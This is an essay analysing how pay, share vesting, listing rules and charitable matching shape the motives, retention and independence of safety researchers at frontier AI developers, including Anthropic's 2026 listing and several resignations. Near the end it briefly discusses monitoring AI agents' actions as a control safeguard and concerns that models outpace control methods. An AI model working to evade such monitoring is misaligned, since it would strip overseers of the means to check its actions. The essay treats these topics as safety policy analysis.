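A penalty can have a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, about $3. The number of late parents almost doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual and now felt they were buying extra time. Another is that they learned how mild the consequences of being late were. A developer that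 charged product teams a small internal fee for skipping a safety review could run into both problems, and teams might keep skipping reviews even after the fee was abolished.

Giving blood and collecting a child are brief tasks, unlike a career. A meta-analysis by the psychologists Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) covered tasks that people perform at length, often at school or work, and pooled results from more than 200,000 people. Those with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not they had a financial incentive, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.45. The correlation was weaker when pay depended directly on performance than when the connection was loose. Intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of quality, while incentives better predicted quantity.

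Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford measured the correlation between motivation and performance, so they didn't show that pay reduces motivation. Their result does suggest that even a very high salary is less of a threat than a bonus for each completed test. Shares fall in between, since an evaluator's own results rarely move the share price. A later experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, described in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, is also mildly reassuring. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives mattered and crowding out was limited, though they had "no good news" on improving recruitment.

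### What a paid good deed reveals

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explain how a reward can discourage good deeds even if it doesn't change how much people care about others. People differ in how much they care about doing good and about money, and others can't see either. Many want others to think well of them. Observers can infer that someone who does a good deed unpaid cares about doing good, but if she is paid, she might be doing it for the money.

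Suppose a developer asks 100 engineers to spend an unpaid weekend testing a model. Ten agree, all because they care about safety, and everybody knows it. The company then offers $500, and 30 more sign up for the money. Now there is only a one in four chance that someone working that weekend is there because she cares about safety. If being known for certain to care was worth $1,000 to one of the original ten, and that value falls in proportion to the chance, she has lost $750 and gained $500. She might drop out if she had barely thought the unpaid weekend worthwhile.

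Bénabou and Tirole put this in a formula. When the two kinds of concern are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, observers who see an unusually large contribution give it a weight of

A / (A + y²B)

as evidence that the person cares about the cause. Here y is the rate of payment, A is the variance of concern for the cause (how much it differs between people) and B is the variance of concern for money. If A and B are equal, the weight is 1 with no payment, a half when y is 1 and a tenth when y is 3. If everyone cared about money equally, B would be zero and payment wouldn't blur anything, because observers would know exactly how much of the effort to put down to it.

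The same reasoning applies to self-image, since people also judge their own motives by what they have done. The reasoning also fits the Swedish result, because no one can suspect donors of wanting money they give away.

Pay at a frontier developer is high and publicly known. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*, reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the company's November stock market listing price. An outsider can therefore infer very little about why someone does safety work there, even if that person joined early for modest pay, when nobody could count on such a return. Those early staff may not mind much, but this uncertainty makes them less convincing when they tell the public that a model is safe.

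### Asking candidates about money

Anthropic tries to find out why people want to join. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero as a result. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests the questions without fully scripting them, which could explain the difference. Two former employees said the question was not asked in their time, but posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025.

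The scenario matches what Anthropic says about itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The question is weak because candidates give up nothing by answering it. Game theorists call such answers cheap talk. A candidate who wants only the shares can say she would accept losing them as easily as one who means it, and both know which answer the company would like. Mills says some candidates buy thousands of dollars' worth of private coaching, which can only make the answers more alike.

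The question could even make selection worse. One Blind user wrote that they had answered honestly, saying they would not be happy if the shares went to zero and that they wanted to do good while building a business that lasts. According to the user, the interviewer didn't seem to like this. (Free Press Journal notes that the account is unverified.) Suppose that 40 of 100 equally able candidates care mainly about the mission and 60 mainly about money. If ten in each group admit that they would be unhappy and the company rejects them, 30 of the remaining 80 care mainly about the mission, so their share falls from 40 to 37.5 per cent.

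An answer separates mission-minded candidates from money-minded ones only if giving it requires a sacrifice larger than a money-minded candidate's gain from the job, but one that a mission-minded candidate would still accept. High pay makes that very hard. If the job is worth $5 million more than the next-best one to a candidate who cares only about money, she would gladly give up $100,000 to look sincere. To deter her, the company would have to demand the whole $5 million, and it would then no longer be offering high pay.

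A developer could learn more about applicants' motives by offering them a choice between two of its own jobs at different pay. If safety staff earned $40,000 less than product engineers with the same skills, a person who cared only about money and could get either job would choose the product team. The difference can be small because both jobs are at the same company and need the same skills. But the lower pay might suggest that the company thinks less of its safety staff, and it would turn away committed people who need the money. Anthropic doesn't negotiate pay, according to Mills, so it also gives up the chance to learn from what a candidate would accept.

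The interview still has some value. Mills reports that candidates must also describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. A story about past conduct is harder to invent than a feeling about the future, and an interviewer can ask for details or check them with a former colleague. The question about the shares may work better as a warning than as a test. Candidates learn from it that the company might one day make a decision that ruins them financially, and some who dislike that idea may go elsewhere. Those who join will have less reason to feel cheated if it happens. Ashraf and colleagues note that health promoters in Uganda whose earnings disappointed them were 14 percentage points more likely to drop out over two years.

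Nobody has seen how Anthropic's staff would react to such a loss. When the company announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, its shares rose by about 7 per cent that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but because the shares rose, the delay did not test the staff's commitment to safety.

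Amodei also relies on candidates' stated reasons for joining. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, hoping those companies will copy it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may cite such practices because getting the job requires cultural fit, which would mislead rivals about how much the practices help with recruiting. Here too, candidates give up nothing by stating the reason, so a rival would learn more by checking whether the offer they rejected was higher.

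### From gift cards to fortunes

The payments in these studies are tiny compared with Anthropic's average stake, which is more than two million times the largest gift card, worth $15, that Lacetera, Macis and Slonim offered in their trial. The day-care fine was about $3, and the higher Mexican salary was a third above the lower one.

A frontier developer is very unlikely to drive people away by paying too much. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, the most a person can lose by being paid is the value of her good name. That was $1,000 in the weekend example, so a payment of $5,000 would have kept every volunteer. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), where students collecting for charity raised less money when they received 1 per cent of it than when they received nothing. Students who received 10 per cent raised more than those who received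 1 per cent, but still less than the unpaid students. High pay could still harm the quality of work that nobody can measure, where motive matters most, and a full team doesn't show that this work is being done well.

The experiments also paid people for a particular act, which is different from giving them enough money to change their whole situation. A $15 gift card doesn't make a donor meaningfully richer. Someone with $40 million can ignore the next bonus, which might free her to do the work for its own sake or to stop working. The studies of crowding out can't show which is more likely.

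The findings on selection are the most useful to a developer because they depend less on the absolute sum than on what else an applicant could earn and what the pay leads her to believe about the job. But the Mexican estimate that a 1 per cent rise in pay brings 2 per cent more willing recruits applies to one employer, and the blood drives suggest that it shouldn't be extended to the whole field. If high pay at Anthropic attracts an evaluator from a university or a small nonprofit, the company gains a safety researcher without adding to the world's total. She may do more good with the company's computing power and access to its models, but the public gains only the difference between her new work and the work she left behind.

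## Equity, vesting and the cost of leaving

High pay can attract a safety researcher to a developer, and unvested shares give her a reason to stay, because she would lose them by leaving. When the share price rises, she has more to lose, but the shares she already owns are also worth more. Once she can sell those, she may be rich enough not to mind the loss.

### What unvested shares weigh

Suppose a safety researcher joins with a grant of $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, with a one-year cliff, and the share price rises fivefold in her first year. The grant is now worth $10 million, of which she owns $2.5 million and would lose $7.5 million by leaving. If the price had not changed, she would lose $1.5 million. Vested shares are normally safe, although OpenAI's exit agreements once put even those at risk. About $208,000 more vests each month, so she gains from staying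 even if she leaves before the remaining three years are up. A rival could therefore win her over by replacing the $7.5 million at once, or by paying her $2.5 million a year on top of her current salary for three years.

How much $7.5 million matters depends on what else she has. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. If her other wealth is W, the unvested shares then weigh

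ln((W + 7.5) / W)

with W in millions of dollars. For someone with $0.5 million this is ln 16, or about 2.77. For someone with $20 million it is ln 1.375, or about 0.32. Both would lose the same $7.5 million, but it weighs nearly nine times as much for the first.

Now suppose both come to think their employer is reckless, and that staying carries a moral burden of 1 on the same scale, which means each would give up about 63 per cent of her wealth to avoid it. The first researcher stays and the second leaves, with the dividing line at about $4.4 million of other wealth. They differ in wealth and not in principles, though an observer might conclude that the one who left had stronger principles.

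These figures ignore the first researcher's $2.5 million in vested shares, which is reasonable while she can't sell them. If her employer let her sell $2 million of them, she would have $2.5 million in hand and the weight of her unvested shares would halve to 1.39. If she could sell them all, the weight would fall to 1.25. Once shares make up nearly all of someone's wealth, the share price no longer affects the weight, which is about 1.39 after one year of a four-year grant, 0.69 after two and 0.29 after three.

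Unvested equity gives staff less reason to stay once they are wealthy, unless they plan to give the money away. An extra $7.5 million adds little to the comfort of someone who already has $20 million, but it does roughly as much for a malaria charity whoever donates it. A researcher who would donate all of it still has nearly the full amount to lose by leaving. Vesting may therefore give the most altruistic staff a reason to stay after it has stopped doing so for everyone else, unless they think that staying does more harm than the donations do good.

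### Who stays

Two firms have measured how well the main developers keep their staff. SignalFire (2025) calculated the two-year retention rates mentioned earlier from the dates people list on their public LinkedIn profiles. The newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies up to August 2026, excluding managers, executives and non-technical staff.

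| Developer | Hires still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, because Meta's AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. The two-point difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be noise, since it would amount to only three people if Anthropic's group numbered 150.

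SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire concedes that some of this imbalance is expected when a fashionable start-up recruits from a larger company with many long-serving staff.

Zeki's ratios mostly reflect growth, which is why they look far more dramatic than SignalFire's rates. If a company's headcount grows by g per cent in a year, with r arrivals for each departure, it must have lost g / (r − 1) per cent of the people it started with. According to Zeki, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. With the ratios in the table, that implies yearly losses of roughly 7 per cent at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI, though the growth rates and the ratios may not cover quite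 the same period. If Anthropic had lost people at the same rate but grown by only 27 per cent a year, as Google DeepMind did, its ratio would have been under five to one instead of 22 to one. Even after allowing for growth, OpenAI's implied loss rate is about three times Anthropic's.

Neither firm reports retention separately for safety staff. The closest figure is Kokotajlo's count for one part of OpenAI's safety work, which had lost nearly half its people by August 2024, much worse than any company-wide rate.

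### Three explanations for one ranking

Anthropic makes the strongest claim to a safety mission, its shares have risen fastest, and it is the youngest of the four. Any of these could explain why it tops both lists. Belief in a mission gives people a reason to stay, and those whose grants have multiplied in value have more to lose by leaving. A young company is usually growing quickly, so it has more promotions to offer and fewer people who have been there long enough to get bored or finish vesting. At the other end, Meta is the oldest and has a weaker claim to a safety mission. Its shares have been publicly traded since 2012, so a new recruit had little reason to expect them to rise twentyfold.

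Andrew Benson, the founder of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, attributes Anthropic's low staff turnover to its share price. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that he told CNN that staff had long known the company was rising fast and what leaving would cost them. That is surely true of some of them. But Benson was explaining other people's motives from outside, and turnover would also have been low if staff had stayed for the mission.

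Google DeepMind fits this pattern least well. It is eleven years older than Anthropic and its staff hold shares in a huge listed parent, yet its two-year retention rate was almost as high. One reason might be that it made leaving for a rival harder. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes reports that Google DeepMind held some researchers to agreements not to join a competitor for six to twelve months, during which they received their normal salary but did no work. Some of them may also have kept listing Google DeepMind as their employer during that time, which would have raised SignalFire's figure.

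Google DeepMind retains staff less well than it did in the second quarter of 2023, when about twelve people joined for each one who left. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people had left recently because of cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, adds that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. The biologists Stern studied were willing to take lower pay for the freedom to publish. The work became less attractive as pay elsewhere improved, so the departures can't show which change mattered more.

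### Selling before a listing

Private companies can make it easier for staff to leave by letting them sell some of their shares. Anthropic allowed limited sales in 2025. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* explains that the company offered to buy up to 20 per cent of the shares held by current and former staff with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. At the listing it was worth about $1.5 trillion, so, ignoring dilution, anyone who sold $2 million of shares in 2025 gave up shares that would have been worth roughly $49 million. That may make staff at other developers slower to sell.

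In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. The company also cut the vesting cliff for new staff from twelve months to six, then abolished it that December. A researcher with a $2 million grant who left after eleven months would have got nothing under the twelve-month cliff, but would keep about $458,000 without one. This matters particularly to safety staff, because someone who sees something alarming in her first months can object without risking her whole first year's shares.

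With fewer restrictions to keep staff from leaving, OpenAI has sometimes paid them to stay. Nolan cites a Reuters report that OpenAI countered offers from Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, with retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more. The earlier formula may explain why the sums were so large. If someone with $20 million in hand and $7.5 million unvested gets another $20 million in unvested shares, the weight of their unvested equity rises from 0.32 to about 0.87. That is still less than a third of the weight that $7.5 million in unvested equity has for someone with $0.5 million in hand.

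### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. Hill.com's estimates, reported by CNN and relayed by Mint, suggest that at the offer price about 5,100 of roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million, about 2,800 held more than $10 million, and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. Staff had not turned these shares into cash. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value had slipped from $1.76 trillion on the first day towards $1 trillion by 28 November. At $1 trillion, the employees' shares would be worth about a third less than at the offer price.

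An employee's hire date affects the value of their equity more than their rank does. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that, according to a New York Times analysis of the prospectus, someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vested. On a four-year schedule, a person hired in November 2024 would own half of that, with the other half still unvested.

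Most companies forbid their staff to sell shares for three to six months after a listing. Mint reports that Anthropic let everyone except its founders sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, and will let them sell another 35 per cent after it publishes its first quarterly results early in 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists several smaller releases in between, starting 27 days after the prospectus, but these also cover some outside shareholders, and it is unclear how many of the shares staff can sell. After the 35 per cent release, most employees will have to use a trading plan, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling, and Anthropic is making many of its staff wait 60. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

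Under these rules, the hold on the researcher with $0.5 million in savings, $2.5 million of vested shares and $7.5 million unvested would weaken in stages. Ignoring tax, further vesting and price changes, its weight would be 2.77 before the listing, 2.40 after she sold 10 per cent of her vested shares and 1.73 after she sold another 35 per cent.

Employees have to stay at Anthropic for their shares to vest, but not to sell vested shares, because former employees can sell too. A selling date can therefore lead to departures only indirectly, for example by giving people enough cash to live on. The table shows what we would expect under each account.

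| Account | Who leaves first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow incentives | Long-serving staff with little left to vest | Soon after big vesting dates, or once they have sold enough to live on |
| Wide incentives | People whose teams lose standing, computing power or influence | After reorganisations, whatever the selling dates |
| Intrinsic motivation | People who find the work duller or less useful than it was | When the work changes, or once they can afford a lower-paid job they prefer |
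| Commitment | People who think the company has broken its word, and people who have finished what they undertook to do | After a broken promise or at the end of a project |

On the morning of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked what it would mean for staff. No wave of departures had become public by the end of November, which is very little evidence either way. Staff had been able to sell only a small part of their shares, and 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows how many did. The months after the first results will be a better test of whether staff leave.

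A rise in departures from Anthropic would be hard to interpret, because the company is also changing in other ways. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, and it plans to hire more salespeople, according to its prospectus. Someone who leaves in March 2027 may do so because she is rich, because the company no longer feels like the one she joined, or because her wealth lets her act on that feeling.

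Comparing employees within the company would avoid part of this problem. Someone hired in 2022 will have finished vesting her first grant, while someone hired in early 2026 has nearly all of hers left to vest. If only financial incentives matter, the 2022 hire should leave first. But most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, so if the mission motivates them, they should stay, or leave in protest if they think the company has abandoned it. If many stay with little of their first grants left to vest, an explanation based only on incentives would have to rely on something else, such as the size of their newer grants.

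A falling share price would also help distinguish between two of the explanations for Anthropic's low turnover, unvested equity and commitment to the mission, since it would make unvested shares worth less without changing the mission. Recent recruits would be affected most, because their grants date from when the company was already worth close to $1 trillion.

### Pledged shares

Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company donates three more for each one. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company matches them one for one. These terms come from CNBC's reporting, relayed by Mint.

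Suppose two employees each have $10 million of vested shares and pledge as much as they can. The one hired in April 2024 pledges $5 million and the company adds $15 million, so charities get $20 million. The one hired in June 2024 pledges $2.5 million and the company adds the same amount, so charities get $5 million. If the match also applies to shares as they vest, it raises the cost of leaving for anyone who cares about the charities. In that case, if the employee hired in April gave up $10 million of unvested shares by leaving, her charities would lose $20 million and she would lose the $5 million she meant to keep.

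The cut-off date also allows an unusually clean test. People hired a few weeks apart in the spring of 2024 joined the same company for much the same reasons, and their shares have risen by similar amounts, so the main difference between them is the charitable match. If those hired just before the date stay noticeably longer than those hired just after, the match is probably why, which would show that concern for others can make an incentive stronger. Perhaps only a few dozen people joined in those weeks, so only a large difference would be detectable.

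Staff have used the scheme heavily. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion. That ratio of 2.3 to one implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged value came from people on the three-to-one terms. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some of it could therefore pay the salaries of people who leave Anthropic to study AI safety elsewhere, which would make leaving financially easier for them even though the scheme makes it expensive for other staff.

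Employees also reportedly earn most of their Class E votes by pledging. According to thezvi, those votes expire when the founders' controlling share does. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this happens once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If people who leave lose these votes, an employee who pledged in order to have a say has one more reason to stay.

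### Judging a model while owning the company

An evaluator whose wealth depends on the share price has a conflict of interest when she judges whether a model is safe to release. Suppose she holds $40 million of shares, about the average at Anthropic's offer price, and expects a release to raise the price by 5 per cent. She would gain $2 million. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a public incident that would halve the value of her shares, her expected loss is only $0.4 million. As a shareholder, she should object only if she puts the chance of an incident above 10 per cent. Her shares give her a reason to catch likely failures that would embarrass the company, but almost no reason to worry about unlikely ones, and none to worry about harm to outsiders unless it moves the price.

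If all her wealth is in the company's shares, this conflict is just as strong however rich she is, because a 5 per cent rise in the share price makes her 5 per cent richer. Selling shares and putting the money elsewhere weakens the conflict. If she had done this with nine-tenths of her shares, the same rise would make her only half a per cent richer.

Unlike selling shares, pledging them can leave her with more at stake in the share price. If she pledges half her shares on the three-to-one terms, her own gain from the release falls from $2 million to $1 million, but her charities gain $4 million because the pledged and matching shares rise too. Her total stake is then larger than before if she values a dollar for those charities at more than 25 cents of her own. On the one-to-one terms, pledging a quarter has the same effect if she values a charity's dollar at more than 50 cents. People who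 pledge half their fortune probably do value it that highly. A pledge is a good answer to anyone who calls her greedy, but her judgement is no more independent of the share price until the charities have received the shares and sold them. If the charities fund AI safety, she may even find it easy to believe that a successful launch makes the world safer.

The founders are in the same position on a much larger scale. Christopher Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into how AI systems work, holds about 243 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If he gives away 80 per cent as he has pledged, a 5 per cent rise would still add about $200 million to what he keeps and $800 million to what he gives. This is not evidence that he has ever softened a finding. Each founder reportedly plans to sell about $250 million of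 shares (Business Today, *Anthropic eyes historic listing*), which would reduce a holding of that size by little more than 1 per cent. Each founder could also still keep the money, because the pledges are "voluntary, revocable", in the words of Canelakes's (2026) headline.

Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that trading plans could let executives speak more openly with staff, since staff can't rush to sell on what they hear. Executives might then share worrying test results too. But an evaluator with a plan knows exactly when she will sell. If she finds a serious fault two weeks before that date, she has a financial reason to delay reporting it until after the sale.

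Holding shares does not always stop staff from asking for restraint in public. Weinberg reports that some early Anthropic employees signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to lead an effort to pace AI development. They included Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training the company's models. Early staff have some of the largest holdings. This kind of restraint was relatively easy to ask for, though, because a slowdown led by the government would also bind Anthropic's rivals. It would be harder for staff to tell their own employer to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs.

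Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's trustees "financially disinterested", but they choose directors and do not test models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. However, directors may own shares, and the committee presumably relies on findings by staff who own shares.

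Accounting rules address the same problem by forbidding auditors to own shares in the companies they audit. A developer could apply that rule to the few people who sign off on releases and pay them in cash, but it would have to defer the cash to preserve the incentive to stay that unvested shares provide. A promise of $7.5 million spread over three years would cost an evaluator just as much to give up as the unvested shares in the first example, and its value wouldn't depend on the launch. The company could still cancel the payments by dismissing her, so the contract would also have to pay her in full if she lost her job after an unwelcome finding.

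## Leaving in protest or staying to influence the company

An evaluator who has sold enough shares can afford to resign when she thinks her employer is reckless. She still has to decide whether the public would be safer if she left or stayed, and people who agree about the danger reach different conclusions.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, club or state gets worse, its members can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their efforts to change it more time to work. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could go elsewhere, but if leaving is too easy, people go before trying to change anything.

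Exit on its own conveys very little. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* points out that someone who leaves a group may have a complaint or may just have moved to a new community. A developer that loses three evaluators in a month can't tell from the departures alone whether anything is wrong, or what it is. A public resignation letter avoids this problem by combining exit with voice.

Hirschman first assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving (exit), while complaining (voice) takes time and effort. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he defended this as good economic reasoning for normal times. But the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, had reminded him that people can find speaking out rewarding in itself. His original assumption fits AI developers poorly, because leaving can cost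 an employee millions in unvested shares and some staff may find protesting rewarding.

Leaving works best when it ends a person's exposure to the harm, as when a diner gives up on a bad restaurant. Hirschman pointed out that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. A parent can move a child to a private school, for example, but the family still lives among people whom the public schools taught badly. A researcher who quits an AI developer no longer helps to build its models, but she also gives up whatever influence she had there, and if a model escapes human control, she is in as much danger as her former colleagues.

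Anyone who cares about the harm therefore has a reason to stay, and that reason gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. Hirschman saw that this could trap people, because someone who stays to prevent the worst may never find the right moment to leave. He also thought, with some irony, that it helps to have a few sensible officials who are too spineless to resign when a powerful state becomes dangerous, since they will still be there in a crisis.

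*Taking Voice Seriously*, a recent contribution to the large literature prompted by *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, argues that people with few ways out are more inclined to organise. Leaders can be expected to respond to discontent when members can leave easily or can't leave at all. Problems arise when leaving is possible but difficult, as it is for many safety staff. A developer may lose its wealthiest critics while unvested shares keep the others in their jobs without giving them more influence.

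### Five resignations

The table sets out five well-known resignations from frontier developers.

| Person | Job | Stated reason | Known financial cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | Long disagreement with leaders over priorities; safety had come second to products | No figure given | Similar work at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | A world in peril from several crises, and the difficulty of acting on one's values | No figure given | Planned to return to Britain and study poetry |
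| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | No figure given | No new job announced |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | Both companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence | All his Anthropic shares | Leaving the AI industry |
| Bilal Chughtai, September 2026 | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind | Models were improving much faster than methods for controlling them | Not reported | Not reported |

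OpenAI had promised Leike's team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but when he left, he said the team had struggled to get enough. A shortage of computing power makes research frustrating for anyone, so his resignation fits an explanation based on incentives, broadly defined, as well as one based on principle. After leaving, he continued to do the same kind of work.

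When Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading developers had quit. Sharma's job fits that description, but Hitzig is an economist with a narrower complaint. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name a decision by Anthropic that he objected to. He left to study poetry, so money was probably not his motive, but his letter could be a protest, a change of interests or both.

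Coxon's case is the best documented. He worked on pretraining, the stage where a model acquires its basic abilities, so for nearly all his career he was making models more powerful. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety and switched to safety research only a week before he resigned. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the dangers of AI.

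He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff must stay for six before any shares vest. He therefore forfeited all his Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. If his grant was worth $2 million over four years, he would have received $250,000 by waiting another two months. That $250,000 is better evidence of his motives than the rest of the loss, because someone who had decided to leave and cared mainly about money would have waited.

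On the logarithmic scale used earlier for unvested shares, the $250,000 weighs about 0.41 for someone with $0.5 million and 0.05 for someone with $5 million. His OpenAI shares could put his wealth near either amount. His post also made him famous, with more than 115 million views by the time Mills wrote about him. Free Press Journal reports that the move to safety work had not lifted his "feeling of impending doom". If he quit partly to escape that feeling, Sen would call that motive sympathy, which benefits the person who acts on it.

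Even so, the narrow incentives account does not easily explain Coxon's behaviour. He forfeited the Anthropic shares, said he was leaving the industry, where his experience was worth the most, and publicly criticised OpenAI while he still owned part of it. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors but expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he accepted that his resignation alone would not slow the race, and that he meant to add one more voice from inside.

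Chughtai announced his resignation the following week. According to Asianet Newsable, he called current understanding of how to train AI systems whose goals match people's "extremely rudimentary", and asked AI companies to coordinate to end a "manic race". His reasons are close to Coxon's, but unlike Coxon, he was a safety specialist. We don't know what he gave up, so we can't use his departure to separate commitment from the other motives.

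### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men.

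Each account could explain Hubinger's decision to stay. He may have valuable shares left to vest, love the research, or think his successor would be less careful. His post does show that people who stay don't necessarily think the danger is small. Publishing it may also have taken some courage, since Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. But his chief executive had been warning about the same danger for years, so Hubinger probably risked less than he would have at a company that played it down.

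### The argument for staying

The usual argument for working at a developer goes like this:

1. Companies will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people help them.
2. If a careful person turns down a job or leaves it, the company will give it to someone who cares less.
3. A few careful people inside a company can make it noticeably safer.
4. A careful person therefore does more good inside than outside.

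One reason to believe that a few people can achieve much is that some precautions take little effort. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that about ten concerned people at an otherwise careless company could still put useful safeguards in place, as long as the safeguards did not inconvenience their colleagues much. For example, they might build a system that checks what AI agents do on the company's own computers.

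The other reason is to persuade colleagues. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's online essay about AI companies, *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, replies that people in an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so each careful member makes the others more careful. The commenter even recommends jobs that make models more powerful. Colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from someone whose job is safety, but they may listen to a worried engineer.

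Staff who rely on persuading their colleagues can also be persuaded by them. Suppose a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent joins 99 colleagues who put it at 1 per cent. If everyone moves halfway towards the average of 1.09 per cent, her estimate falls to about 5.5 per cent, while theirs rise to only 1.045 per cent. A respected team leader would have more influence than this, but a new recruit could easily have less.

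A company can also tolerate dissent without acting on it. Hirschman described how members of Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War became the administration's official dissenters. Their objections were easy to discount because everyone expected them. A safety team that opposes every launch and loses every time is in much the same position, and its existence may reassure outsiders who don't know how often it loses.

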